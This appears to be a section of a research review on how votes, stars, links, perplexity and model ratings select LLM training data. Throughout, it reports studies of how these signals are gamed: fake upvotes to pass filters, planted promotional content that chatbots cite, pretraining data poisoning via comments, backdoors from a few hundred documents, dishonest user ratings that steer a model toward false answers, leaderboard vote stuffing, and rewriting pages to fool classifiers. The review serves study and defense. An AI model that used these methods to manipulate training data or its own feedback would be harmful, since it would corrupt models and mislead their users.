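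An unauthorized experiment gives a rough idea of how well Reddit detects fake accounts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers said that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 initial accounts within two weeks. The other 13 kept commenting. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of what these accounts wrote, notes that moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. The sample was small and the accounts wrote comments rather than manipulating votes, so the result is weak evidence of how well Reddit detects accounts built only to vote.

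Small-scale manipulation is probably the hardest to measure. Glenski and Weninger distinguished large groups that agree to vote together from "vote nudging", in which someone asks a few friends for early upvotes. They considered most large campaigns easy to detect. They described nudging as the easiest and most common kind of vote manipulation, but said it was difficult to know how much of it happens. The friends have real accounts and may even like the post.

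### How few false votes can matter

If an item's honest score is below a filter's threshold, the number of false votes that would change the decision is

false votes needed = threshold − honest score

If the honest score already meets the threshold, false upvotes change nothing.

Reddit counts an author's own upvote, so a post starts with a score of 1. WebText required at least 3 karma, so a link that nobody else voted on would need only two fake upvotes to qualify. A single fake downvote could exclude a page that had exactly 3.

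OpenWebText2 adds up the scores of posts that share a link. One person could therefore get a page in without any false votes by posting it from three accounts, as long as nobody voted the posts down.

A new repository would need five fake stars to pass the filter that Ben Allal and colleagues tested, and the smallest batch that merchants usually sell is 50. StarScout ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspect stars, so its results can't show how many projects passed a 5-star filter with help from a few friends or second accounts.

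When the threshold is low, even a small share of missed false votes can affect many posts. If Reddit missed one false vote for every hundred it removed, about 20,000 a day would remain, enough to lift 10,000 posts from a score of 1 to 3. The actual number of posts lifted would be lower, because people who fake votes usually want a post to be seen and put many votes on it, and even a thousand false votes on one post can change at most one filtering decision.

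Raising the threshold makes faking harder, and so does requiring a larger lead when comparing scores. If a developer makes a preference pair from any difference in votes, one false vote can decide which of two tied answers counts as better. The two-to-one lead that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend also makes pairs harder to fake, since an answer competing with a score of 40 would need 80.

Influencing a quality classifier would take many more false votes. Even 1,000 fakes among the ELI5 answers behind the *DataComp-LM* classifier would be only 0.5% of its positive examples. Nobody has tested how many fakes it would take to change the classifier's choices noticeably. An author who wants a page to pass could instead rewrite it to suit the classifier.

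Old data is also protected, because people who buy votes on Reddit today can't change WebText or the 2019 collection of ELI5 answers behind Olmo 3's classifier. The risk applies to new collections and any dataset that developers keep updating with recent posts and scores.

### Marketing aimed at chatbots

Companies now plant content for chatbots to repeat, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the founder of an agency that writes Reddit posts for brands. She said that ChatGPT had cited some of the posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of them.

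The posts affected answers too quickly to have worked through training. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and base their answer on the pages they find. A new post can reach an answer this way as soon as a search engine lists it, but a change to training data has no effect until the developer trains and releases a new model.

The best measurement of this marketing comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two promotional articles for an invented company and traced a wider network from the accounts that published them. They searched for the clients named in those accounts' other articles and looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms and inferred that the 1,985 they analyzed had published 466,357 promotional articles.

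They then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in categories where the network had clients. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages published by known network accounts. The higher one includes any page that names the client, so it also counts genuine coverage. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named a client, and 68% named the leading brand in the same category. The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so the figures don't apply to chatbot answers in general. They also can't show that the articles caused the recommendations, since the assistants might have named some of these brands anyway.

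The accounts had a median of 9 followers on Bilibili, the video site at the center of the study. The network reached the assistants without much of an audience, although Social Media Today suggests that faking upvotes could be the most influential way to manipulate AI answers about products.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) also found that short promotional passages could sway AI agents that search the web and write reports. The researchers added the passages to pages on their way to the agents, so no false claims appeared online, and they didn't fake any votes. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of subreddits about medical supplements said people were already trying this. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that r/biohackers banned discussion of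 peptides because sellers had posted so much disguised advertising.

Planted posts may also enter training data later. The Star reports that OpenAI and Google's parent company have agreements to use Reddit's content, but it's unclear from these agreements whether either company uses votes to select training data.

### From a planted comment to a trained model

False votes can change a model through pretraining only if they get a text past a filter that would otherwise have excluded it, the text survives the remaining filters, and the model learns enough from it for the effect to outlast later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested all of this except the votes. It used comments under ordinary web pages to study data poisoning, in which someone places content in training data to change how a model behaves.

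They first estimated how likely a comment was to reach a training dataset. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments in their own copies with planted text. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the training dataset for Olmo 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the text extracted from the page | 71.9% |
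| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, so the chance for a randomly chosen page is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

For a page known to have comments, the figure is about 4%. The filters apply to whole pages, so a planted comment can get in because the article above it is good. The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the same filters. Text planted through online advertisements had almost no chance of reaching the dataset, because Common Crawl's stored copy of a page doesn't include the ads.

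The estimate is probably too high for real websites. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they couldn't measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would remove. They also tested only one set of filters, and the largest companies' filters may differ.

They then trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, planting text in the training data that favored one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often the models preferred the favored company when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Each cell first lists the score of a model trained without planted text. Fine-tuning here means further training on example conversations, none of which contained planted text.

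| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% → 73.9% | 56.5% → 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% → 73.3% | 55.1% → 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% → 73.0% | 54.8% → 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% → 72.9% | 53.5% → 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% → 71.5% | 51.3% → 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text shifted every model by about 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning removed more of the shift in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The tests used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the remaining shifts of 1 to 3 points in the two largest models could easily be due to chance.

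When planted text made up only 0.001% of tokens, it still moved the largest model by 11 points before fine-tuning and by 2 points afterward. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that share is 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If 4% of planted comments survived, someone would have to post about 5 million of them.

Graf and colleagues call the attack practical partly because earlier work found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. They estimate that getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. But a backdoor can use a phrase that hardly ever appears elsewhere, whereas planted text about Boeing has to compete with everything else about the company in the training data. The experiment on brands therefore doesn't show that 250 comments would change what a model recommends.

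The study also didn't test the role of votes. The planted comments needed no upvotes, because the filters didn't use scores. If a developer kept only comments with at least 3 votes, fake votes could help a planted comment get in, but the threshold would also exclude planted comments that nobody had promoted. It might therefore reduce this kind of poisoning overall, even if votes were easy to fake. To find out, researchers would need to compare planted comments with and without added votes in a dataset filtered by score.

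### False ratings from a chatbot's users

Fake ratings can reach a model more directly through feedback buttons, because a developer may train on the ratings themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether users could change a model's factual answers just by writing prompts and rating the replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of dishonest and ordinary ratings, then asked it to choose between true and false statements about financial news.

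With a few hundred dishonest ratings, the model chose the false statement most of the time, and adding ordinary ratings weakened the effect only slightly. When the researchers combined 1,000 dishonest ratings with 2,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it still did so 73% of the time. Without any dishonest ratings, the figures were 27% and 32%. The researchers trained the model 240 times for each combination, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

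The ordinary ratings in the experiment may have counteracted the dishonest ones less than real ratings would. They came from a collection the model had already trained on, and they concerned unrelated subjects, so none of them contradicted the false news. Even in the most diluted case, dishonest ratings made up 9% of the total. By comparison, Meta's heart reward model, described earlier, learned from about 100,000 hearts, so 300 false ones would make up 0.3%. Hilel and colleagues also tested only one model, and they acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings.

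The original study used a training method that learns from single ratings. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also appears with DPO, a common method that learns from preference pairs. The weakness is therefore less likely to be specific to one training method, but the result still needs testing on larger models.

False votes can also distort public comparisons of chatbots. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Adding fewer than 2,000 false votes, under 2% of the total, raised many models by two or three places. Adding up to 10,000 raised some by as many as 20. False votes on matchups between two other models could also raise a model, because its ranking depends on how strong its competitors appear to be. The study examined rankings, not training, but false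 votes could mislead developers who test reward models against votes like these.

### Finding coordinated accounts

Coordinated accounts are easiest to recognize when they work together repeatedly. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that first finds distorted rating patterns and then examines the accounts involved. In one test, the researchers kept the manipulated ratings fixed and varied how often the same accounts supplied them. As reuse increased, the method's AUC rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.80.

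This should help detect merchants, who have to reuse accounts to make a profit. It helps less against someone who needs only two extra votes, because two friends who each vote once leave no pattern to find. The lowest thresholds are therefore the easiest to reach with fake votes and the hardest to protect.

Promotional accounts leave more evidence because they publish articles, and Tang and colleagues detected them well. In a hand-labeled sample of 72 accounts, 92% of the accounts their rule flagged belonged to the network, and the rule flagged 92% of the accounts that belonged. Detection from wording alone works much worse, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.68 for the three automatic detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried on planted passages. The planted text was more fluent than what people normally write on these sites, so a filter that removed awkward writing would have kept the advertisements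 and discarded genuine comments.

GitHub shows who starred a project, and He and colleagues have published StarScout's code, so a developer choosing code can check the accounts directly. The researchers warn that StarScout's evidence isn't strong enough to punish anyone, but choosing training data requires less certainty, since leaving out an innocent project does its owner little harm. Reddit doesn't reveal who voted on a post, so outside developers have to rely on the company to remove false votes.

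### Limiting what one account can do

He et al. suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active users, or from developers who use the code. This would make throwaway accounts less useful for faking popularity. But about 15% of the accounts in fake star campaigns had a realistic mix of activity, and some of those may belong to real people.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulated coordinated rating on Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate notes that add context to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In the simulation, up to five new accounts working together could get 2.1% of 10,000 unpublished notes published. Up to ten accounts could get 32.1% published, and up to twenty could get 69.5%. Twenty accounts with an established rating history did about as well, at 66.5%.

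The study also proposes adding a rule to publish notes sooner, with a safety margin apparently meant to keep a note from depending on a single supporting rating. In a worst-case test, the margin cut the success rate of a lone false account from 1.4% to 0.1%. Twenty false accounts succeeded about 70% of the time with or without the margin.

Developers might still be able to protect feedback buttons by counting only a few ratings per person. *LLM Hypnosis* warns that one user could supply all the dishonest ratings. With a limit, that user would need many accounts, which might make the coordination easier to detect. Hilel and colleagues tested diluting dishonest ratings with ordinary ones, but they did not test a limit of this kind.

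### Waiting before using votes

Waiting before using votes to filter training data would give websites time to remove false votes and delete the accounts behind them. The star data suggests this could work well on GitHub, where most repositories with fake star campaigns were active for less than ten days and 90% eventually disappeared. A developer who checked that a project still existed a few months after its stars arrived would avoid most of these repositories.

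This is an inference from how long the repositories lasted, and nobody seems to have tested it by training models on fresh and delayed votes. Waiting also doesn't remove false votes that are never detected, including those from friends. In He and colleagues' data, accounts that starred projects in groups stayed active for about as long as ordinary ones.

Graf and colleagues propose a related check for web pages that compares copies of the same page from different dates and treats newly added comments as riskier. They haven't tested it. A developer who applied it strictly would also lose recent discussions, which may be the only source on a new subject.

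### Checking the trained model

General tests are poor at detecting this kind of change. Hilel and colleagues found that their model's score on a short version of MMLU stayed around 60% however many dishonest ratings they added. Standard tests also missed most of the manipulation by Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

A more specific test can detect a change if the developer knows which subjects to test. Graf and colleagues found the bias towards Boeing by comparing a poisoned model with a clean one on questions about Boeing and Airbus. A developer could make a similar comparison before and after each round of feedback training, using questions about products, companies and recent news that people have a reason to manipulate. But no list could cover every possible target, and nobody has measured how often such an audit would find a change when the auditors don't already know its subject.

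If a group of ratings looks suspicious, a developer can also retrain the model without them and compare the answers. Each of Hilel and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour, so this would be cheap for a model of that size. Retraining a large commercial model would cost much more, and the developer would first have to find the suspicious ratings.

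## Which other measures of quality work, and can they be gamed too?

Ratings by a language model have better evidence behind them than votes or stars. In one controlled test, training on text chosen using these ratings worked about as well as training on random text for 50% longer. But authors can raise a page's rating by rewriting it in the style of Wikipedia, without creating any fake accounts. Links between websites, the popularity measure that web crawlers use, have mostly done little better than chance.

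### Links between websites

A link is a little like an upvote, but it takes more effort to give. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, use links to decide what to fetch next, so popularity shapes the pool of text before any quality filter runs. Common Crawl relies on harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that many other sites can reach in a few links.

In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) compared three ways of crawling web pages to find good training text. Each simulated crawler collected 20 million pages from a stored collection of 900 million English pages. One gave priority to the pages with the most incoming links, and another chose pages at random. The third, Craw4LLM, scored every page it found with the *DataComp-LM* classifier and followed the links on the highest-scoring ones.

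They then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each set, using 32.9 billion tokens each time. As an upper limit, they trained another model on pages from the top-scoring 10% of the whole collection. Averaged over 23 tasks, the model trained on the most-linked pages reached 69.5% of that model's score, compared with 78.1% for random pages and 95.3% for Craw4LLM's pages. When the link-based crawler collected twice as many pages and kept the better half, its result rose to 83.3%, still below the 87.7% that a random crawler reached the same way.

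Craw4LLM still relies partly on popularity, because its classifier was trained in part on highly upvoted Reddit answers. It also has to fetch a page before scoring it. The simulation left out limits that real crawlers face, such as how often they may visit a site.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) helps to explain why links do so badly. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, scored about 3 million pages from 532,628 sites with ten classifiers and simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of them. When the crawler visited the most central sites first, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as when it visited sites in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

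Part of the problem lies in the classifiers. The *DataComp-LM* classifier, trained on English examples, gave the median non-English site a score of 0.29 and the median English site 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, so language distorts the correlation between centrality and the classifier's score. That correlation was slightly negative across all sites (−0.08) but slightly positive among English sites alone (0.06). Both correlations are too weak to be much use to a crawler.

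In Ostendorff's simulation, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then went deeper into the sites with the best samples collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as one that crawled every site to the same shallow depth. Ostendorff judged quality by classifier scores and trained no language models, so it is unknown whether the gain would lead to better models.

Developers may still get useful information from links if they don't assume that more links are better. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each, all from the same pool. Selecting by PageRank didn't improve results, as the *DataComp-LM* team had also found. Badoni and colleagues then measured how often a site lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Training on an equal mix of the highest- and lowest-scoring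 sites gave an average of 41.4% on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% for random pages. Adding the *DataComp-LM* classifier's scores raised the average to 43.8%.

They tried several measures and mixing ratios, so the best result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Still, the result fits the idea that variety helps more than popularity.

Website owners have long created links to rise in search results, and Ostendorff cites research on detecting such links from as early as 2004. A mixture that takes half its text from obscure sites would be even easier to get into, since anyone can set up an obscure site.

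### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If every one of them had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time.

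Developers usually compute perplexity with a small model trained on text they trust, and keep the pages that score low. The open dataset *RedPajama* (2024) includes perplexity scores from a model trained on Wikipedia, and its pages are grouped by score into a "head", "middle" and "tail". For the French part of their training data, Godey and colleagues combined these groups with their own quality labels. They kept medium-quality pages only if they were in the head, and dropped the whole tail.

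*LP Data Pipeline* (2024) adds a second model, trained on bad text, and uses both models to label examples for a classifier that runs on ordinary processors. It counts informal social media posts as bad text, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind Dolma's vote-filtered Reddit data.

Perplexity is appealing because it takes little compute. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a project that used a small model's perplexity scores to select training text for larger models, which then performed as well as models trained on the full dataset.

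Predictable text isn't always good, however. A page that repeats "click here to read more" forty times is very easy to predict, while a careful report on a village council is hard to predict because it is full of unfamiliar surnames. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, criticize perplexity filtering for letting through simple and repetitive content. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) gives examples of the other error, where perplexity filtering misjudged good passages with many names. In that paper, perplexity scores also showed little relation to a language model's ratings of the same text.

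Gaming the measure should be easy, because a chatbot's ordinary prose is already smooth and predictable, as Zhang and colleagues' planted advertisements were.

### Ratings by a language model

A language model can also judge a page directly. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating billions of pages this way would cost too much, so they trained a smaller model, with about 110 million parameters, to predict the ratings. A common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

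Godey and colleagues tested the resulting dataset by training four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the 10% of web pages that the team itself had rated highest had the best averages on five tests, ahead of training on unfiltered pages. But FineWeb-Edu came from a different collection of pages, so the ratings may not explain all of its advantage.

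*QuRating* describes a fairer comparison, in which every model's training text came from the same pool of 260 billion tokens. Wettig and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better of two texts instead of grading each one. They had ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, and GPT-3.5's pairwise choices matched their ranking better than its grades from 1 to 10 did (rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.61).

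Researchers collected judgments on 250,000 pairs of texts for each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They converted these judgments into a rating for each text using the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to turn pairs of Reddit answers into rewards. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the ratings and used it to score the whole pool of texts.

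Wettig and colleagues didn't simply take the top of the list. They drew documents at random, with the chance of drawing each one proportional to

e^(rating / τ)

A small value of τ (tau) strongly favors the highest-rated documents, and a large one makes all documents almost equally likely to be drawn. At the preferred value, τ = 2, a document rated 2 points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Models trained on only the highest-rated documents did very well on some tasks and poorly on others.

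With this softer selection, a model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen for educational value did better on all ten tasks than one trained on random text, by 1.8% on average. A model trained on random text needed about 50% more steps to do as well. Sampling by ratings also beat the other methods tested, including perplexity filtering. Choosing text for its writing style produced the models that best predicted ordinary text, but it barely improved their results on the tasks.

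Scoring the pool took the equivalent of 520 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, scoring the 240-trillion-token crawl that Mohri and colleagues discuss would take about 480,000 hours. Godey and colleagues processed 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 processor hours, using a smaller model that read only the first 512 tokens of each.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, applied the method to code in *Seed-Coder* (2025). A chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek rated 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. ByteDance trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict these scores, with an average error of 0.91 points, and used it to drop roughly the worst 10% of files. SantaCoder's 5-star filter removed a far larger share. ByteDance supports its filter with benchmark scores recorded while its models were training.

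When ByteDance rated web pages about code, the ratings depended heavily on neat formatting. Online shops and documentation scored high, and forums scored low even when they contained valuable discussions. The developers corrected this by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of sites.

They also kept using stars. To teach the model how code changes over time, they collected 74 million saved changes, or commits, from 140,000 repositories. Each repository needed at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. A popularity signal makes sense here because a rating of one file can't show whether anyone else found the project worth using.

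### Writing for the rater

A website's owner can't see how a developer will rate a page, but guessing which style will do well isn't hard. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

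The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia scores rose by more than 0.4 points. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. According to the paper's summary, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but the detailed results give 6% for that classifier and slightly over 7% for one of Nvidia's, at a threshold of 3.

Some of the rise may be deserved. A clearly organized explanation can be more useful to a learner than a messy one with the same facts, and the rewriting model may not have preserved every fact. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also didn't train a model on the rewritten pages to see whether they did any harm. But the result shows that a spammer could get low-rated pages past the filter with a single automated prompt, whereas buying enough votes to do the same leaves accounts that a website can trace.

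The original ratings may be too generous as well. Three students each rated 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The sample consisted of pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

### Removing bad text or finding good text?

Developers often describe a quality classifier as a way to find more text like their positive examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, dispute this. An ideal classifier's ranking depends on the ratio

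how common a kind of page is in the good examples / how common it is in the crawl

Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the crawl, for a ratio of 2. Another kind makes up 4% of the good examples and 1% of the crawl, for a ratio of 4. The second kind is less typical of the good examples, but the classifier ranks it higher because it differs more from the rest of the web.

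Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected using several sets of positive examples, including the mixture of OpenHermes and ELI5 answers. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most sets, including that mixture, filtering too strictly made the models worse at predicting the positive examples. If stricter filters had kept finding text more like the examples, the models should have kept getting better at predicting them.

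This weakens the case that upvotes made the ELI5 examples useful. If the classifier helps mainly by removing the web text that looks least like an explanation, an answer with 5 votes may be as useful for training it as one with 5,000.

In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, while one trained directly on the "high-quality" set behind the filter reached 50.1%. To get enough text, the researchers had built that set from the top 20% of a web crawl, as ranked by an earlier classifier. The experiment therefore mostly compares a strict filter with a looser one.

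They also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If it does, training on cleaner text should make a model better at predicting even the dirtier text. The cleaner sets mostly passed when documents were dirtied by shuffling their tokens, but not when a classifier ranked the documents, which suggests that the classifier's score largely reflects style and subject. Gururangan and colleagues' study of school newspapers had suggested something similar.

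### Leaked exam questions

Benchmarks may make some classifiers look better than they are. Questions from public tests such as MMLU often end up on web pages, and a model that has trained on a question has an unfair advantage when tested on it. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked the whole set with four classifiers. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* placed every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%.

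If a developer keeps only the top 5% and trains on the same number of tokens as before, each leaked question in that 5% becomes 1/0.05 = 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked leaked questions high. Godey and colleagues' classifier, which looks for accurate and well-written text instead of teaching material, didn't raise their ranking much.

The experiment used clean, separate copies of the questions, whereas real leaks often appear on cluttered pages. It also doesn't show how much of any model's score comes from leaks, since a classifier that rates exam questions highly will probably do the same for pages that teach the subject properly.

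Godey and colleagues found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data for OLMo 2, which its developers had filtered with the *DataComp-LM* classifier, compared with 1% for the first OLMo, which used a different classifier. Some of the matches are stock phrases that could appear anywhere. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but Mistral 7B, another company's model, also scored 5.4 points higher on them. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into many companies' training data.

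Benchmark scores can also understate how well a filter works. Godey and colleagues trained models on well-written text. These models scored below most comparable models on benchmarks, but an AI judge tended to prefer their writing. Further training on a mix that included the benchmarks' test questions made their scores competitive but their writing somewhat worse.

### Measuring the effect on the model

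The most direct way to judge a document is to train on it and see what happens. In April 2026, Xing and colleagues at Peking University (not the group that ran the tweet experiments) published a study of this approach for code. They define a document's score as

effect of x = L(M) − L(M after one training step on x)

where M is the model and L is its loss, or prediction error, on a set of programming problems with known solutions. A positive effect means that the document helped.

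Suppose the loss starts at 1.2000 (the numbers here are invented). One training step on document A, a short function that sorts a list, lowers it to 1.1992, so A's effect is 0.0008. The researchers then restore the model and train it for one step on document B, a script that cleans up a spreadsheet. This raises the loss to 1.2005, so B's effect is −0.0005, and the researchers would keep A and drop B.

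Now suppose the problems are about data analysis and the loss starts at 0.9000. A step on A might raise it to 0.9003, and a step on B might lower it to 0.8994. The effects are then −0.0003 and 0.0006, so the choice switches from A to B. In practice, files that helped with HumanEval's short programming problems tended to slightly hurt performance on a set of data science problems, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.38.

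A file's effect also depends on how far training has progressed. Scores from a model trained on 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with scores from the same model after 100 billion. The scores became more stable later in training, and the most harmful files were easier to identify consistently than the most helpful ones.

To test the method, the researchers scored 20,000 files and continued training their 1.1-billion-parameter model on either the higher-scoring half or the lower-scoring half. Over repeated runs, the model did better on most of seven tasks after training on the higher-scoring half. The researchers didn't train on a random half for comparison, so the experiment shows that the scores can separate better files from worse ones, but not how much a developer would gain by using them. The scoring problems also came from the same benchmarks as the final tests, and for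 HumanEval they were the same 164 problems.

Each score requires a training step and then a measurement on the whole set of problems, which is far too slow for billions of files, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the scores. Even after 80,000 examples, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the real scores, and selecting files with it worked no better than choosing at random.

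Conventional measures predicted the effects poorly too. Perplexity showed no consistent pattern across tasks. When GPT-4o rated the files for educational value, the average effect fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4. This is evidence against using those measures for code, but it isn't decisive, because the researchers never trained models on the files that perplexity or GPT-4o would have chosen. A file might also help only in combination with thousands of similar ones, and a test of a single training step would miss that.

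Nobody can fake a file's effect on benchmark results by buying votes, but a file that contained the benchmark's solutions would score extremely well. Anyone who knew which problems a developer used could write such a file. Files with accidentally leaked solutions would also score well, so this method needs an even more careful search for leaked questions than a classifier does.

### Popularity against the alternatives

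Some experiments compare popularity with other measures using the same pool of data and equal amounts of training text. Most of them test links, and in Yu and colleagues' simulation, selecting by links did clearly worse than selecting with a classifier. The SantaCoder tests come closest to such a comparison for stars, and the star filter did worse there than two other simple filters.

The best result for votes is still the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which outperformed every other filter the team tried, but votes helped choose only some of its training examples. None of these experiments ranks the same documents both by votes and by a language model's ratings.

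A useful experiment would test whether votes add information to a language model's quality ratings. Researchers could take forum answers that the model had rated equally, from threads of similar age and subject, and divide them into those with many votes and those with few. They would then train a separate model on each group, using the same number of tokens. If the answers with many votes produced the better model, votes would contain information that the ratings lack.

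Votes seem most likely to help where readers have tried the advice, which a rater can't do. The last column of the table lists such cases, but they are conjecture because nobody in these studies tested them.

| Signal | What it tracks | Best evidence | How to game it | Where votes may add information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | How well connected a site is | Most-linked pages did worse than random ones in *Craw4LLM*; a mix of central and obscure sites beat random pages by 1.6 points | Buy or trade links | Which pages on a large site are worth reading |
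| Perplexity | How predictable the wording is | A small model's selection reportedly matched the full dataset | Write smooth, bland or repetitive text | Good text with unusual names or wording |
| Classifier trained on good examples | How much a page differs from the ordinary web | Best filter in the *DataComp-LM* tests | Copy the format of the examples, such as a question with a short answer | Which of two similar explanations is right |
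| Language model's rating | Educational value, along with tidy style | 1.8% average gain over random text in *QuRating* | Rewrite the page in the style of Wikipedia | Untidy forum threads, and advice that readers have tried |
| Measured effect on the model | Immediate gain on chosen tasks | The better-scoring half of the code files beat the worse half on most tasks | Include solutions to the test problems | Useful skills that the chosen tasks don't cover |
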